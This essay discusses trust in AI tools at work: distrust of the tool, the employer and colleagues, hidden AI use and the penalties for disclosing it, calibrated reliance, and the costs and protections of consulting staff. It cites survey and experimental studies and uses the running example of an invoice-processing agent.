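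A large company could test whether it matters when staff are consulted about an AI tool by consulting them before the launch at half its sites, chosen at random, and after the launch at the rest. It should then compare the two groups of sites on both the errors that reach customers and how satisfied employees say they are.

### Three objects of trust

When employees say they don't trust AI at work, they may distrust the tool, their employer's plans for it, or how their colleagues use it. For example, an invoice manager may trust an AI agent to read a total correctly but still suspect that the finance director plans to cut her team. She may also have stopped trusting a colleague's purchase orders since he began writing them with a chatbot.

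Better software would do little about the second and third of these. The finance director could promise in writing not to cut jobs for a period, and then keep that promise. The buyer would have to start checking his orders.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG (*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*). The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). Fifty-four percent of respondents were wary of trusting AI. They had more confidence in its technical ability than in its safety, security and effects on society, which helps to explain why people who distrust AI still use it.

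Two in five employees said they thought AI would replace jobs in their area. Three in five had seen or heard of other employees using AI inappropriately, and half said they used AI instead of working with colleagues or supervisors to get something done.

Poor AI-assisted work can damage trust in whoever sent it. In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp reported a survey of 1,150 American office workers. Forty percent had received AI-generated work in the previous month that looked good but had little substance, and 42 percent of those recipients considered the sender less trustworthy as a result. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the loss of trust is plausible.

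### Hidden use and disclosure

A reviewer can't adjust how she checks AI output if she doesn't know AI produced it. Gillespie and colleagues found that over half of employees avoid revealing when they use AI at work and present its output as their own. Two in three said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Almost half admitted using it in ways that broke company policy. These answers come from more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

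The survey relies on people's own accounts and doesn't show how serious the mistakes were. It counts an employee who pasted an AI-written greeting into an email alongside one who sent a client invented figures. It also ended before AI agents had become common in offices, so hidden AI use may look different now.

Employers had given their staff limited help. In advanced economies, only about half of employees at organisations that use AI said their employer offered training in responsible use. Across all the countries, two in five said there was a policy on generative AI. Half of employees feared being left behind if they didn't use AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that this pressure and the gaps in training and policy may encourage careless use. That is plausible, but a single survey can't establish that they cause it.

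Employees also have a selfish reason to keep quiet about using AI. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which participants judged managers, analysts, professors and others at work. Participants consistently had less trust in people who disclosed that they had used AI, even when disclosure was compulsory. But they had even less trust in people whose AI use was exposed by someone else.

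In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll report four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did tend to judge AI users that way.

Suppose a clerk's manager would trust her 10 points less if she admitted using AI, and 25 points less if the manager found out she had hidden it. She can expect to keep more trust by hiding it unless she thinks the chance of being found out is above 40 percent. At most offices, that chance is probably much lower.

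An employer could have its software mark AI-assisted documents automatically, so that employees don't have to disclose AI use themselves. This wouldn't remove the penalty for using AI, but it would stop the penalty from falling only on honest people. The software wouldn't detect a chatbot on an employee's own phone, though, and most employees who use AI at work use free public tools rather than ones from their employer, according to Gillespie and colleagues. Managers who want disclosure will also have to stop treating AI use as a sign of laziness, at least where they have asked employees to use AI.

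### When more trust is a bad outcome

Rising trust is a success only if the AI, the employer or the colleague deserves it, though companies often treat rising trust in AI as a success in itself. A reviewer needs to match her reliance on the agent to how reliable it is at each task, which may require her to trust it more on totals and less on bank details.

Lower trust after disclosure can be useful for the same reason. Disclosure works if learning that AI drafted a memo leads a reviewer to check its citations, but not if she decides that the author is stupid and rejects a sound memo.

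The survey by Gillespie and colleagues found that people with AI training trust AI more. An employer should welcome this extra trust only if those people also find more errors. Similarly, in the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had been free to modify an algorithm's forecasts were more likely to think it was better than they were. They were right, but people who believed the same of the invoice agent would be wrong when it came to handling account numbers.

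Employees can also trust their employer too much. If the older colleague assumes that a careful company must have tested the agent with fake invoices, he may not report the overwritten bank details. A drop in error reports might mean that the agent has improved, that staff have stopped looking, or that they have given up on getting an answer. To find out, the company could plant a false account number in a draft, with the payment blocked, and see whether anyone reports it and how long the report takes to reach somebody who can change the agent.

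### Objections to giving feedback

Employees may fear that their feedback will train their replacement. They have some reason to, since the call-centre assistant in *Generative AI at Work* seems to have passed on the best agents' habits to other agents. If an older employee explains how he recognises a false invoice, the company may eventually turn his explanation into a rule and decide it no longer needs him.

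A worker has no reason to accept on faith the usual assurance that AI will free him for better work. A written agreement on what the company may do with staff feedback would be firmer, and it could include a share of the savings or a guarantee of work for some years. The company can also ask for less information. A report that the AI agent overwrites account numbers reveals very little of the worker's skill, whereas a recording of everything he does on his screen might reveal most of it.

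Reporting an error can expose the person who reports it to blame. If a manager says that she approved a draft with the wrong account number, her report can be used as evidence against her. Even reporting somebody else's error may lead the finance director to ask why she didn't notice it earlier.

American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 by having pilots and others report safety problems to NASA, which isn't their regulator. NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A company could have its internal auditor receive reports, and it could promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake. In a team of six, though, everyone may guess who wrote an anonymous report, so the promise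 matters more than the anonymity.

A written report can also protect whoever makes it, because it proves that she raised the problem.

Managers have their own objection, that consultation slows everything down. It does, and the delay costs money. Processing 400 invoices a week by hand at six minutes each takes 40 hours, while reviewing the agent's drafts takes five. At £30 an hour, each week without the agent costs the company £1,050. Six weeks of consultation would cost £6,300, so if preventing one £18,400 fraud were the only benefit, consultation would have to raise the chance of preventing it by about 34 percentage points. A one-week consultation would have to raise it by only about 6 points.

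The company can therefore keep consultation short where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, and take longer over decisions about dismissal or workload. It can also let the invoice agent draft approvals during the consultation while clerks keep entering the bank details themselves. Findings on adjustable algorithms suggest that a little influence over a system can make people more willing to use it, so the company may recover some of the lost time later. A useful first step would have been to ask the older colleague to spend an afternoon trying to cheat the agent.
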